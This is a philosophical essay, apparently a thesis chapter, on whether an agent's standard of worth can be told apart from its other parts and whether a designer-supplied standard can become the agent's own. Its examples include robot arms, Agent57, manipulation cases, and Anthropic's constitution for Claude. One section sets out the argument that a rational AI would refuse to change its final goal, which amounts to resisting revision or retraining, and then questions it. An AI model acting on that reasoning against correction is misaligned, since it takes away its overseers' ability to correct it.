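An engineer can replace an agent's standard of worth only if it is a separate part that she can find. In the robot arm it is, because somebody wrote it as a separate formula. The views that stress selecting goals, extending the goal space or owning the standard all assume that other agents divide in the same way. If an agent doesn't, the question of which part must be its own may have no answer. Nobody can establish the division just by watching what an agent chooses.

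### Three explanations of the same choices

Suppose we find another arm with the same cubes and lamp, but can't see its code. Over a long period, it practises pushing in half of its attempts, reaching in a quarter and stacking in a quarter, and it never tries to light the lamp. At least three different combinations of goal space, selection method and standard of worth would explain this behaviour.

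| Division | Goal space | Criterion | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing lamp | Pushing, reaching, stacking | Pushing is worth 0.69, reaching and stacking 0 | Softmax with T = 1 |
| Worthless lamp | All four | Pushing is worth 2, reaching and stacking 1 each, the lamp 0 | Picks in proportion to worth |
| Fixed wheel | All four | All four are equally worthwhile | Spins a wheel with two slots for pushing, one for reaching and one for stacking |

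All three arms produce rates of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, but each neglects the lamp for a different reason. The missing-lamp arm can't represent the lamp goal, the worthless-lamp arm ranks it at the bottom, and the fixed-wheel arm has no slot for it, even though its standard of worth doesn't count against it. Someone who thinks an agent must be able to extend its goal space would object to the missing-lamp arm's list of goals, but the arm's choices don't show that the list is why it neglects the lamp.

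Softmax is a common rule for turning worth into probability:

p(g) = exp(C(g)/T) / Σ exp(C(h)/T)

Here C(g) is the worth of goal g, and the sum runs over every goal h in the goal space. The temperature T sets how loosely the sampler follows the criterion. The sampler nearly always picks the goal with the highest worth when T is low, and picks all goals about equally often when T is high. For the missing-lamp arm, the exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, which gives the observed rates.

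We can also run the calculation backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

C(g) = T · log p(g) + constant

The constant is T times the logarithm of the sum, so it is the same for every goal. We can therefore take the logarithms of any sampler's choice rates to get a criterion that it follows by softmax, as long as it gives every goal in its space some probability. This works even for an arm that picks goals by rolling dice, whose criterion ranks all goals equally. The claim that an agent picks its goals by softmax over their worth is therefore consistent with any such sampler.

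We can't recover the temperature from the rates either. The rates are the same if pushing is worth 0.69 more than reaching and T is 1, or if it is worth 6.9 more and T is 10, so we can't tell a slight preference at a low temperature from a strong one at a high temperature.

The equation fails for the lamp because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Softmax gives every goal in the space some chance, so a probability of exactly zero means the goal is outside the space, the goal is infinitely bad, or the agent doesn't use softmax to select goals. In practice, we never observe a probability of exactly zero. A thousand attempts without the lamp are compatible with a probability of up to about 0.003, so the lamp could also be an ordinary goal of low worth.

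Watching how the choices change as the arm learns doesn't remove the problem, because we can take the logarithms again for each learning history. It gets worse if the arm looks ahead, since it might practise pushing for its own sake or because pushing will make stacking easier later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of the equation for agents whose choices affect their later situation and who receive a bonus for varying their actions. If such an agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), its reward function has the form

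f(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here λ, the size of the bonus, acts as the temperature, γ is the discount factor, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. An observer can assign any values v, and some reward function will produce exactly the observed behaviour. If the future doesn't count, γ is zero and the equation reduces to the one for the arm.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

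Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a similar problem for a machine that tries to work out what people want from what they do. Since people make systematic mistakes, the machine has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any pair for which p(R) equals the observed behaviour is a possible explanation. But every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. So even knowing what a person would do in every situation would not, by itself, rule out any account of what she wants.

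Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the data, does not rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair, and they find that some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair can be. In one, the planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero for everything. In another, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function assigns 1 to whatever the person in fact does. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these pairs add only a few lines to that. A sensible explanation would be longer because it would also have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

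Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step only informally and state it as a conjecture. Simplicity fails as a test even without it, because reversing both halves of a sensible pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the description by little more than two minus signs. So simplicity can't distinguish a woman who pursues what she wants from one who wants the opposite and always chooses wrongly. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which can't be derived from behaviour alone.

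Their basic proof applies unchanged to goals if we replace the planner with the sampler and the reward function with the criterion. The fixed wheel corresponds to a planner that ignores the reward. We can also construct a reversed arm whose criterion values the lamp at 2, reaching and stacking at 1 each, and pushing at 0, and whose sampler picks goals in proportion to 2 minus their worth. It would choose goals at exactly the observed rates while ranking the lamp highest.

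The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows which actions are available, whereas ours also has to work out the goal space, so even more divisions fit. Second, a sensible account of the arm takes only a few lines, unlike one of a person, and may well be among the shortest. But the reversed account would be about as short, and so would one that assigns the whole formula to the sampler and leaves the criterion blank.

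We can also read the arm's code. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate what this might add with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are good or when they are bad. But this helps only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a programmer can label any number "worth" without changing how the arm runs.

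### Changing one part at a time

An engineer can change something and see what happens, as well as read the names of variables. Suppose that worth reflects learning progress in both the missing-lamp and worthless-lamp arms, and that each arm regularly tests itself on every goal it can represent, but we can't see the results.

She might first make the lamp learnable by connecting it to a button, so that it lights only when the gripper presses the button. In the worthless-lamp arm's self-tests, success at the lamp falls from about 50% to perhaps 10%. This change counts as learning progress even though it is a fall. If the worths of 2, 1 and 1 represent changes of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the lamp's change of 0.40 gives it a worth of 8, and the arm spends two thirds of its attempts on it. The other two arms behave as before. A shift towards the lamp would show that the arm's choices respond to what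 it can learn, which is evidence of self-selection.

If nothing happens, she can add the lamp to the goal space. The missing-lamp arm will then try it, even if its worth starts at zero, because softmax gives every goal some chance. The exponentials become 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the lamp gets a fifth of the attempts and pushing still gets twice as many as reaching. This would show that the goal space had kept the arm from trying the lamp. The fixed-wheel arm still never tries it, so a goal can be in the space even though the sampler can't pick it.

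Replacing the criterion separates all the cases at once. Suppose the engineer undoes the other changes and installs a criterion that values the lamp at 2, stacking at 1 and the other two goals at 0.

| Arm | Pushing | Reaching | Stacking | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every arm, before the change | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Missing lamp | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Worthless lamp | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
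| Fixed wheel | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the rates change, the pattern shows how the rest of the arm uses the supposed criterion; otherwise, the criterion had no effect. The original arm, which follows learning progress, would respond to all three interventions, so its three components are separate in the practical sense that an engineer can change one and predict the effect from knowing the other two.

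This evidence is limited because connecting the button only produces more behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that watching an agent in many tasks may not be enough to determine how it divides into components. A defender of the fixed wheel could say that the wheel redraws its slots whenever the success rates change. That would fit the result, but the wheel would then be calculating learning progress, so it would contain a criterion. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant, but they assume that the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into choices, including the value of λ. In general, an observer can identify one component only by assuming something about the others.

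Replacing the criterion also doesn't settle what to call the parts. The reversed arm's numbers could also be read as penalties, which would give it a sensible criterion and a sampler that prefers goals with low penalties. Both descriptions predict the same results for every experiment on the code. They differ on whether the arm thinks well of the lamp, and an arm this simple may have no opinion of it.

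### Where the agent ends

Even if we know exactly how the parts work, we may not know which of them belong to the agent. One example is Agent57, a game-playing algorithm that adjusts its own balance of game score and curiosity. A "meta-controller" makes the adjustment by picking one of 32 settings, each of which fixes the weight of a novelty bonus and the discount factor (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020).

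Colas and colleagues classify Agent57 as autotelic, with no change to its code, by counting the controller as part of the agent and the weight of the bonus as a goal. They say its developers treat the mechanism as independent of the agent, but the developers' usage varies, since they also write that the controller "allows the agent to control" how much it explores.

Claims that an agent selects its own goals require the selecting to happen inside the agent, so they depend on where we draw its boundary. If we may draw it anywhere, any system can qualify. For example, we could count a robot arm and its engineer as one agent and say that it sets its own goals.

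*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning theory. Programs that play Atari games usually shrink the picture before their network processes it, and we can count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment. The program does the same thing either way, but the theoretical value of an action can change, along with what theorists can prove about the program. In Jiang's smallest example, the learner can't tell apart two equally common situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 with the boundary in one place but only −0.5 with it in the other, though the learner earns 0.5 in both cases. Jiang proposes relying on results that hold wherever we draw the boundary.

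Some claims about Agent57 pass that test. For example, past game scores influence how much weight novelty gets in the next episode, whatever we count as the agent. But the claim that Agent57 selects its own goals fails it. We can't drop the reference to the agent's boundary, because we need it to explain why a pupil whose piano teacher picks the exercises isn't selecting them herself.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the difficulty affects agency in general. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. They argue that whether a system is the source of its actions, has a goal or adapts to its circumstances also depends on prior choices, which they call arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because some places to draw a line can be better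 than others even when a claim depends on where we draw it. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for drawing it are defensible. One they mention, which goes back to Daniel Dennett, is to choose the description that best predicts or explains what the system does.

This principle gives a reason to treat the controller differently from the piano teacher. Both respond to a learner's record and determine what the learner does next, so mutual influence doesn't distinguish them. But the teacher also falls ill, takes on other pupils and changes her mind about music, so we predict her better if we treat her as a separate person. The controller's behavior depends only on Agent57's scores and its own random draws, so we lose nothing by treating it and the network as one system. Operational closure, the test that Di Paolo and Iizuka use, would be another ground for the distinction, but a stricter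 one, since it requires the parts to keep one another going.

Prediction won't always give a single answer, since an engineer repairing the controller has good reason to treat it as a separate device. But prediction still supports Colas and colleagues' decision to count the controller as part of the agent, and on that basis Agent57 selects its own mixture of rewards. This doesn't make Agent57 self-governing, because the game score that guides the controller is still other people's standard. Widening the agent's boundary to include the games would put that standard inside the agent, but wouldn't make it the agent's own.

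### One set of weights

The three components are hard to tell apart in a language-model agent. A designer might give a model the prompt "propose an interesting task for this robot arm" and have the arm attempt whatever it writes. The model's weights and the prompt together determine which tasks it could propose, which it favours and which it picks. If the designer changes "interesting" to "useful", the model will propose different tasks, but she can't tell how much she has changed the goal space and how much the standard of worth, because the model never lists its options before choosing.

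Such a model does contain a softmax. It scores every word or word fragment that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities, usually with an adjustable temperature. One could read a criterion off the probabilities of whole goals, as with the arm, but it would depend on the wording, because the scores reflect how well a word continues the text. A wordy description of stacking the cubes is usually less probable than a short one, so the same goal would rank lower when the model describes it at greater length.

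Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, discuss a related problem, how to tell whether such agents are curious. They distinguish explicit systems, whose parts an outsider can inspect, from implicit ones, in which the relevant computation may happen inside the network. If nobody has tested an implicit system, they would conclude only that its curiosity is undemonstrated. They also propose tests that intervene on the agent. For example, if an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task, the experimenter should switch off its internal reward for learning and see whether the preference disappears. This test is much like replacing the arm's criterion, and it requires a reward signal that the experimenter can find and switch off.

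A designer can make the components easier to find by having the model write them down. The model might list twenty tasks, score each of them, and then choose one. An experimenter could alter the scores before the model chooses. If the model followed the altered scores, they would be working as a criterion. If it still picked the same task, the scores would not be affecting the choice, and whatever ranked the tasks would still be somewhere in the weights or the prompt.

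The agent's boundary is no clearer. As Amayuelas and colleagues point out, a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so anything it learns during that time has to be kept in its context or an external store. A designer's instructions and the model's own notes from an earlier session both reach it as text in the same context. If we count only the weights as the agent, we leave out what it has learned in use, but if we also count the context, we include the designer's instructions.

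## Whether a standard supplied by a designer can become the agent's own

Even when we can find an agent's standard of worth, someone else may have supplied it, as an engineer supplied the robot arm's formula for learning progress. Some people conclude that the standard remains the engineer's. Others think its source doesn't matter, provided the agent now has the right relation to it.

The arm is too simple a case to decide between them. It can't think about its criterion, so most accounts of ownership exclude it whoever wrote the formula. A better test would be a reflective arm that starts with the same formula but can also represent it, ask whether progress is worth having, compare progress with other things it cares about, and act on the answer. Its engineer supplied both the formula and the ability to reflect, so the main remaining objection to calling the standard its own is where the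 standard came from.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

In Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows the laws and the complete state of the universe, she can create a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring the event about. In the passage Fischer quotes in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, the adult Ernie is mentally healthy and self-controlled, deliberates reliably, and has no relevant attitudes that anyone forced on him. Many people still judge that he isn't responsible for what he does.

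De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), explain how philosophers use manipulation cases to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible in a deterministic universe. These philosophers judge that the manipulated person is neither free nor responsible. They then claim that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary people in a deterministic universe, and conclude that those people aren't free or responsible either.

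Derk Pereboom reaches this conclusion in small steps, through four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills White after reasoning in a strongly egoistic way, and only the source of the egoism changes. One can construct a parallel series for the arm.

| Case | Source of Plum's egoism | Source of the arm's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates | The engineer sets the weights by remote control before each choice |
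| 2 | Manipulators program him in advance | The engineer writes the formula before the arm first runs |
| 3 | An egoistic society instils it as he grows up | The arm picks up a taste for progress from the people who train it |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world, with no manipulator | Ordinary physical causes, with nobody intending the result |

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the last. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined each decision. Michael McKenna starts from the last case instead. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in this ordinary case, so she should suspend judgement about it and, by Pereboom's own steps, about the first case too.

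The arm cases distinguish operational independence, having goals that depend on one's own learning history, and self-government, which people often conflate. In the first case the engineer intervenes in every choice, so the arm isn't operationally independent. In the other three it is, and its goals can depend on its own learning history. But it seems no closer to governing itself in the last row of the table than in the second. If lightning had scrambled the arm's memory and happened to produce the formula for learning progress, the arm's preference for learning progress would be no more its own than when the engineer typed the formula.

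Mele's stories about people suggest the same. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. One night, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees that the desire fits all her values, and kills him. Many people would hold Chuck responsible for his murders, since he worked to become wholehearted about cruelty, but wouldn't hold Sally responsible for killing her neighbour. In a variant, an electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie in the same way. If she isn't responsible either, the trouble with Sally's new values can't be only that somebody intended her to have them.

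These arguments offer less support than they seem to for the claim that a person's standards can be her own but a machine's cannot. They rest on the premise that Ernie is no different from the rest of us, so anyone who wants to treat designed agents as a special case has to reject that premise and name the difference. One possible difference is that manipulators bypass their victim's capacities for judging and controlling her own values. That explains what is wrong with Sally's change, but Ernie had no capacities to bypass when Diana did her work, and neither did the reflective arm when its engineer wrote the formula. The other possible difference is that the victim serves the manipulator's purposes. On this view, the formula could be the arm's own if lightning produced it but not if the engineer typed it, which is hard to believe.

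A standard supplied by engineers doesn't become the agent's own just because the engineers, unlike Diana, can't foresee what the agent will do. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, who has murderous values implanted in her by manipulators, but whose next step is undetermined. Until the last moment she may kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other, or pass out. If she isn't responsible for the murder she commits, then the fact that a particular choice is open doesn't make up for where the values behind it came from.

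### Goals that belong to the designers

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), asks whose goals a machine pursues or sets. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the signs are unclear, it may decide to overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user accordingly. The software's workings don't fully explain that decision, which makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa concludes that any goals such a system sets for itself are sub-goals of a higher goal that people chose.

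Popa grants the system a minimal kind of agency, because it is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself according to a goal or norm. But the goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system. She thinks this would be true even of artificial organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might give them that ability because it costs less than making every generation from scratch. The research project would then explain why the organisms had offspring.

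On Popa's account, the arm pushes a cube to make progress, and it seeks progress because the engineer wants a versatile robot. Covrigaru and Lindsay counted pushing as one of several top-level goals, but Popa places the top level in the engineer's plans.

But the arm's standard can differ from the engineer's goal. For instance, the criterion that favours success rates near one half draws the arm to the lamp, which doesn't make it more versatile. The engineer's wishes explain why the formula exists, but the formula guides the arm. Popa could call this mismatch a failure of design. She says something similar about a Mars rover that learns its own way of exploring and falls into a hole, which defeats the purpose people sent it for. Her main aim is to keep people responsible for the harm that learning machines do, and for that purpose it is right to focus on the designers' goals.

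But a designer can be responsible for an agent's standard while the agent owns it too. A daughter's love of farming can be her own even if her parents raised her to take over the farm and evolution explains why she likes watching things grow. If the reflective arm thought about learning progress, gave it up as its standard, and adopted one its engineer had never wanted, it would be hard to say which of the engineer's goals the new standard served.

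### Frankfurt and Christman on the history of a value

Frankfurt holds that a person owns a motive by identifying with it, whatever its history. He wrote in 1988 that how autonomous a person's choice is does not depend on "the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose". He later accepted that this applies even to manipulation. If a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for the choices that flow from it, provided that their desires and attitudes are reasonably well integrated. On this view, Sally is responsible for the murder she commits after a manipulator gives her a new character.

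De Marco and Cyr report that Fischer defends this answer by suggesting that our reaction to manipulated people is a response to their lack of autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. This may save the claim that Sally is to blame, but it means accepting that her implanted values don't make her autonomous, and her autonomy is what matters here.

On Frankfurt's view, the arm's formula isn't its own because the arm doesn't identify with it, and it doesn't matter that an engineer wrote it. The reflective arm could identify with its preference for progress and so own it, even if the engineer had programmed that identification at the same time as the formula. She could then make a self-governing agent with any standard she liked by also programming it to approve of that standard. Frankfurt could accept this too, but it means that a designer can supply an agent's ownership of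 a standard along with the standard itself.

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, gives history a limited role. He imagines a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, which she had forgotten. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she isn't autonomous with respect to it. But deploring what happened to her doesn't make her devotion non-autonomous if she would still keep it.

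To be alienated from a trait, in Christman's sense, is to feel it as an external constraint, want to be rid of it and resist its effects. Someone can avoid alienation without identifying wholeheartedly with a trait, because she can accept a tension in her character with irony or regret. Christman requires an autonomous person to be able both to reflect on her traits and to alter those that alienate her, since an addict may understand his craving perfectly and still be unable to change it. She doesn't have to actually reflect on a trait, as long as she wouldn't repudiate it if she did.

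There is no fact about how the original arm would feel if it learned where its formula came from, and getting an answer would require building a different machine. Christman also requires an autonomous person to be competent at reflecting and choosing, so the arm doesn't count as autonomous merely because it never objects.

Suppose the reflective arm learns from the engineer's old notes that she chose learning progress because it was easy to compute. It may think this a poor reason and still find progress worth having, in which case the standard could be its own. Or it may come to see the formula as merely a computational convenience and try to stop following it. Then the standard isn't its own, even if the sampler keeps applying it. Two reflective arms with the same history could therefore differ in whether the standard is their own, and so could two Ernies who learned about Diana.

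The engineer may have arranged the arm's reaction to the notes. Christman anticipates this problem by ruling out reflection under influences that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves little room for questions. To test for such an influence, the engineer could install the criterion that favours the lamp, give the arm an equally candid account of its origin, and see whether the arm approves of it as warmly. If the arm approves of every standard she installs, regardless of what else it knows and cares about, its approval is no evidence that any of them is its own.

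Reflection can also go wrong when nobody has manipulated it. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin but on reflection mistakes his feelings for a friend's concern. Similarly, if the reflective arm's description of its criterion didn't match the formula it acts on, the arm would be approving of a standard it doesn't follow.

### Choosing a standard takes a standard

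Requiring an agent to have chosen a standard in order to own it leads to an infinite regress. Strawson (1994) sets out this regress for responsibility in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, in what he calls the Basic Argument. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on what they are like mentally. To be truly responsible for the act, they must therefore be responsible for being like that, which requires having consciously and successfully chosen to be so. But a reasoned choice needs principles of choice, P₁, such as values or ideals. To be responsible for the result, they must also have chosen P₁, using earlier principles, P₂, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so true responsibility is impossible. Chance doesn't help, because people aren't responsible for random changes in their character either.

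A method for designing artificial agents has the same structure. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, wanted to know which reward function a designer should give a learning agent. They define the best one as

r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of candidate reward functions. The history h records what happens when an agent learns from the reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, and the fitness function F scores each history. An outer search compares reward functions by fitness, while each agent spends its lifetime learning to get the reward defined by the function it was given.

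In one experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of 36 squares with two boxes, whose positions changed from one lifetime to the next. When the agent opened a closed box, the box stayed half open for one step and then opened fully, letting the food escape. The agent could eat only on the step right after it opened a box. Each meal added one point of fitness. In the harder version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000, so it could earn no fitness in that time.

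The experimenters searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, and gave positive rewards when the agent was not hungry. The small difference between the two penalties made opening boxes worthwhile for its own sake. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives learning to open empty boxes, so they were ready to eat food as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

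No one wrote that reward function by hand, and it rewards something that isn't part of the fitness function. It looks rather like curiosity. But the agent had no part in choosing it and couldn't change it. The outer search selected it using a fitness function, a set of possible rewards and a range of environments that the experimenters had fixed.

The arm could run the search itself, trying learning progress, novelty and intermediate difficulty for a week each and then keeping whichever had taught it the most skills. It would have selected its own criterion, but by counting skills, as the engineer had told it to do. If she let it choose between counting skills and some other measure, it would need a further measure to make that choice.

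Mickelson connects this regress to the zygote argument. On the explanation she develops, Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself in the way freedom requires, and deterministic laws don't explain that failure. If so, he would still lack free will without Diana and in an indeterministic universe, and everyone else would lack it for the same reason.

The regress doesn't show that designed standards are worse than others. Strawson argues against a kind of responsibility that would make it intelligible to send people to heaven or hell as a matter of justice. He agrees that people can change themselves, and denies only that this could make them ultimately responsible for what they are. His requirement of self-creation is also open to question, since Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some common-sense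 ideas about moral responsibility support it and others contradict it. If owning a standard required choosing it without any prior standard, nobody would own one. We must either accept that conclusion or look for a kind of ownership that doesn't start with a choice.

### Ownership without a first choice

One possibility is that a standard belongs to an agent because it coheres with the agent's other values, beliefs and plans, whatever its origin. This is close to Frankfurt's requirement that a person's attitudes be well integrated, and it does not require the agent to have chosen the standard beforehand.

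Sally's case shows why coherence at a single moment can't be enough. The psychologists erased everything that would have conflicted with her new values, so those values fit together perfectly when she wakes up. If we also require coherence over time, Sally fails because her desire to kill clashes with the life she remembers, while Ernie passes because he never had other values. The reflective arm would also pass if it built up a set of concerns and plans in which learning progress had a place. The original arm's formula is coherent only in a very weak sense, because the arm has nothing else that could conflict with it.

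Owning a standard may instead depend on being able to revise it. The reflective arm might find that rapid progress at stacking damages the cubes, and give progress less weight because it also cares about the cubes. Later it might learn that the cubes are easy to replace and care about them less. It would judge each value by the others and never have to judge all of them at once, so it wouldn't need an infinite series of standards. Agent57 can't revise its standard this way because it has no other value by which to judge the game score.

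Strawson would answer that the values the arm starts with determine how it revises them. That is a good reason to deny that the arm is ultimately responsible for the outcome, but it doesn't follow that the outcome belongs to the engineer. She may be unable to predict which values will survive and may dislike the ones that do.

A more serious difficulty is that some people can't give up their deepest commitments, and we don't consider them less autonomous for it. In his later book, *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman denies that an autonomous person must be psychologically able to revise her commitments, since some commitments define a person completely. A mother who couldn't stop caring about her son is hardly alienated from her love. It seems better to require that an agent be able to assess a standard and change it if it fails the assessment. The mother can meet this condition even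 if her love would never fail, but the original arm can't.

Ownership may also come in degrees. According to De Marco and Cyr, Cyr thinks compatibilists should hold some manipulated people responsible to a lesser degree. McKenna thinks such people are fully responsible for what they do but responsible for fewer things, because they aren't responsible for the characters they act from. Suppose Sally lived with her new values for ten years, argued about them, dropped a few and rearranged her life around the rest. They would seem more her own than they did at first, though just as horrible. Similarly, the reflective arm might own very little of its standard when the engineer switches it on and much more after testing and altering that standard, with no exact moment at which the standard becomes its own.

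This leaves open what the degrees measure. They can't measure time alone, because the original arm could follow its formula for a century without owning it any more than it does now. The degree of ownership would have to depend on how well the standard fits the rest of the agent and how much the agent's own assessment has shaped it, so the appeal to degrees needs the other two replies.

### Whether a rational agent would change its final goal

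A familiar argument in writing about future AI implies that a rational agent would never revise its most basic standard, even if it could. Totschnig calls it the predominant view in that literature and attributes it to Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. On this view, a rational agent chooses whatever best serves its current final goal. If it adopted a different final goal, it would work for that one instead, which would usually leave the old one less well served, so it has a reason to refuse the change.

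Suppose the reflective arm has learning progress as its only final goal and considers replacing it with tidiness. It predicts that it will learn thirty more skills if it keeps its goal and two if it changes, but that the table will always be tidy if it changes. Because it judges both outcomes by learning progress, it prefers thirty skills to two and gives the tidy table no weight. It would reject any other replacement for the same reason, unless adopting it produced more learning progress. The arm might well switch to novelty for a month if that taught it more, but only as a means to learning progress.

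People who accept this argument conclude that an AI can't be autonomous in the philosophical sense. Totschnig replies that the argument rests on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values. He thinks a general AI, one that develops an understanding of the world and itself, may well modify its final goal as that understanding grows. He claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone can build such an AI today.

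It seems questionable to assume that a final goal's content stays fixed while the agent's beliefs change. The reflective arm wants to learn skills, but at first it may have only a rough idea of what a skill is. Pushing a cube to the left and pushing it to the right might be two skills or one. The arm has to decide as it learns more about its body and about cubes, but its original goal doesn't determine the answer, and a different answer would lead it to value different things.

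A defender of the argument could say that the arm is only finding out what its goal was all along. But one can say this about almost any change of goals, and then the claim that rational agents keep their final goals would rule nothing out. The argument works best for an agent with one precisely defined goal and no doubts about how to interpret it. Many planned machines may be like that, but the reflective arm has several concerns and can judge each by the others.

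Whether a goal is an agent's own depends on whether the agent keeps or changes it because of its own assessment, so keeping a goal isn't a sign that somebody else owns it. If a mother refused a pill that would make her stop caring about her son, she would be judging the pill by the love it would remove, and we wouldn't think her any less self-governing for that. A fault, on the other hand, could replace an agent's final goal without making the new goal the agent's own.

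### Minds designed to have particular values

In "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discuss what designers would owe to a machine that could own its values. They worry that designers may be tempted to build a machine that has the moral importance of a human being but would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its makers. The machine's enthusiasm wouldn't reassure them, because its makers would have instilled it. They argue that such an AI should have a proper appreciation of its own worth and the freedom to explore values other than the ones its designers might impose.

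This fits the view that ownership depends on a capacity to revise. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask designers to leave a machine's initial values open to challenge. They don't ask for a mind without any values, which could hardly explore anything. But designers also have to install this openness, and they could do it badly. For example, a machine that could consider other values but always found them faintly ridiculous would have little freedom to explore them.

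Adam Bales argues in "Against Willing Servitude" (2025) that designing AI systems with moral status to serve people willingly would violate the systems' autonomy in a morally problematic way. If he is right, a servant's contentment doesn't excuse its designer. The servant might still come to own its desire to serve, though, because being wronged by a designer doesn't rule out ownership. Someone can wrong another person by the way he shapes her values, and she can later examine those values and keep some of them while condemning what he did. Christman's revolutionary could do this if she still believed in the revolution after learning about the kidnapping.

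Anthropic faces this question with Claude, its language model. In January 2026 it published a constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and it also uses the document in training. Anthropic hopes Claude will come to see these values as its own. It hopes for a kind of freedom in which Claude's actions and attitudes express who it is in a coherent way that it rationally endorses. This resembles ownership by coherence and endorsement. Anthropic explains its reasons for much of what it asks, and says it wants to know where Claude disagrees.

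Anthropic acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and therefore doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right. For the same reason, the endorsement is weak evidence that the values are Claude's own. On Christman's view, whether they are would depend mainly on whether the training guarantees approval or leaves room for Claude to reject some of the values on reflection. If the same training would have made Claude approve equally of a constitution with the opposite values, its approval would be evidence of what the training method can do and very little evidence about Claude itself.

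In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight for the time being, which includes accepting correction and retraining even when it disagrees. Claude may object, but Anthropic decides whether to change Claude's values. On the mandate account, Claude is therefore a delegated agent, whatever it thinks of those values. On the ownership-by-revision account, the answer is less simple, because Claude's objections could lead Anthropic to alter the document. Claude's own assessment would then have helped shape its standard, but only because Anthropic agreed to listen.

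## What experiments with language-model agents show

Experimenters can test what a language model such as Claude does when nobody gives it a task. They can change its instructions, its memory or the goals on offer, and watch what it does next. They can't open the model and find a formula for worth, as they could in the robot arm.

### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* describes thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, each alone on a small simulated island for thirty hours. Eko is Claude Opus 4.7 running in a programming assistant, with a simulated body and a folder of text files. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the highest called the Spire. Eko reads the position of every object as text, and it can walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. Every hour, the experimenters cleared the model's context and reset the island. Only the folder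 was kept, with one file for events and another for techniques and facts.

Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever Eko stopped, a program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The agents stacked towers, climbed platforms, laid out mandalas and constellations, threw cubes through the ring and bowled with the rock. Some rested for a while by replying with only a full stop.

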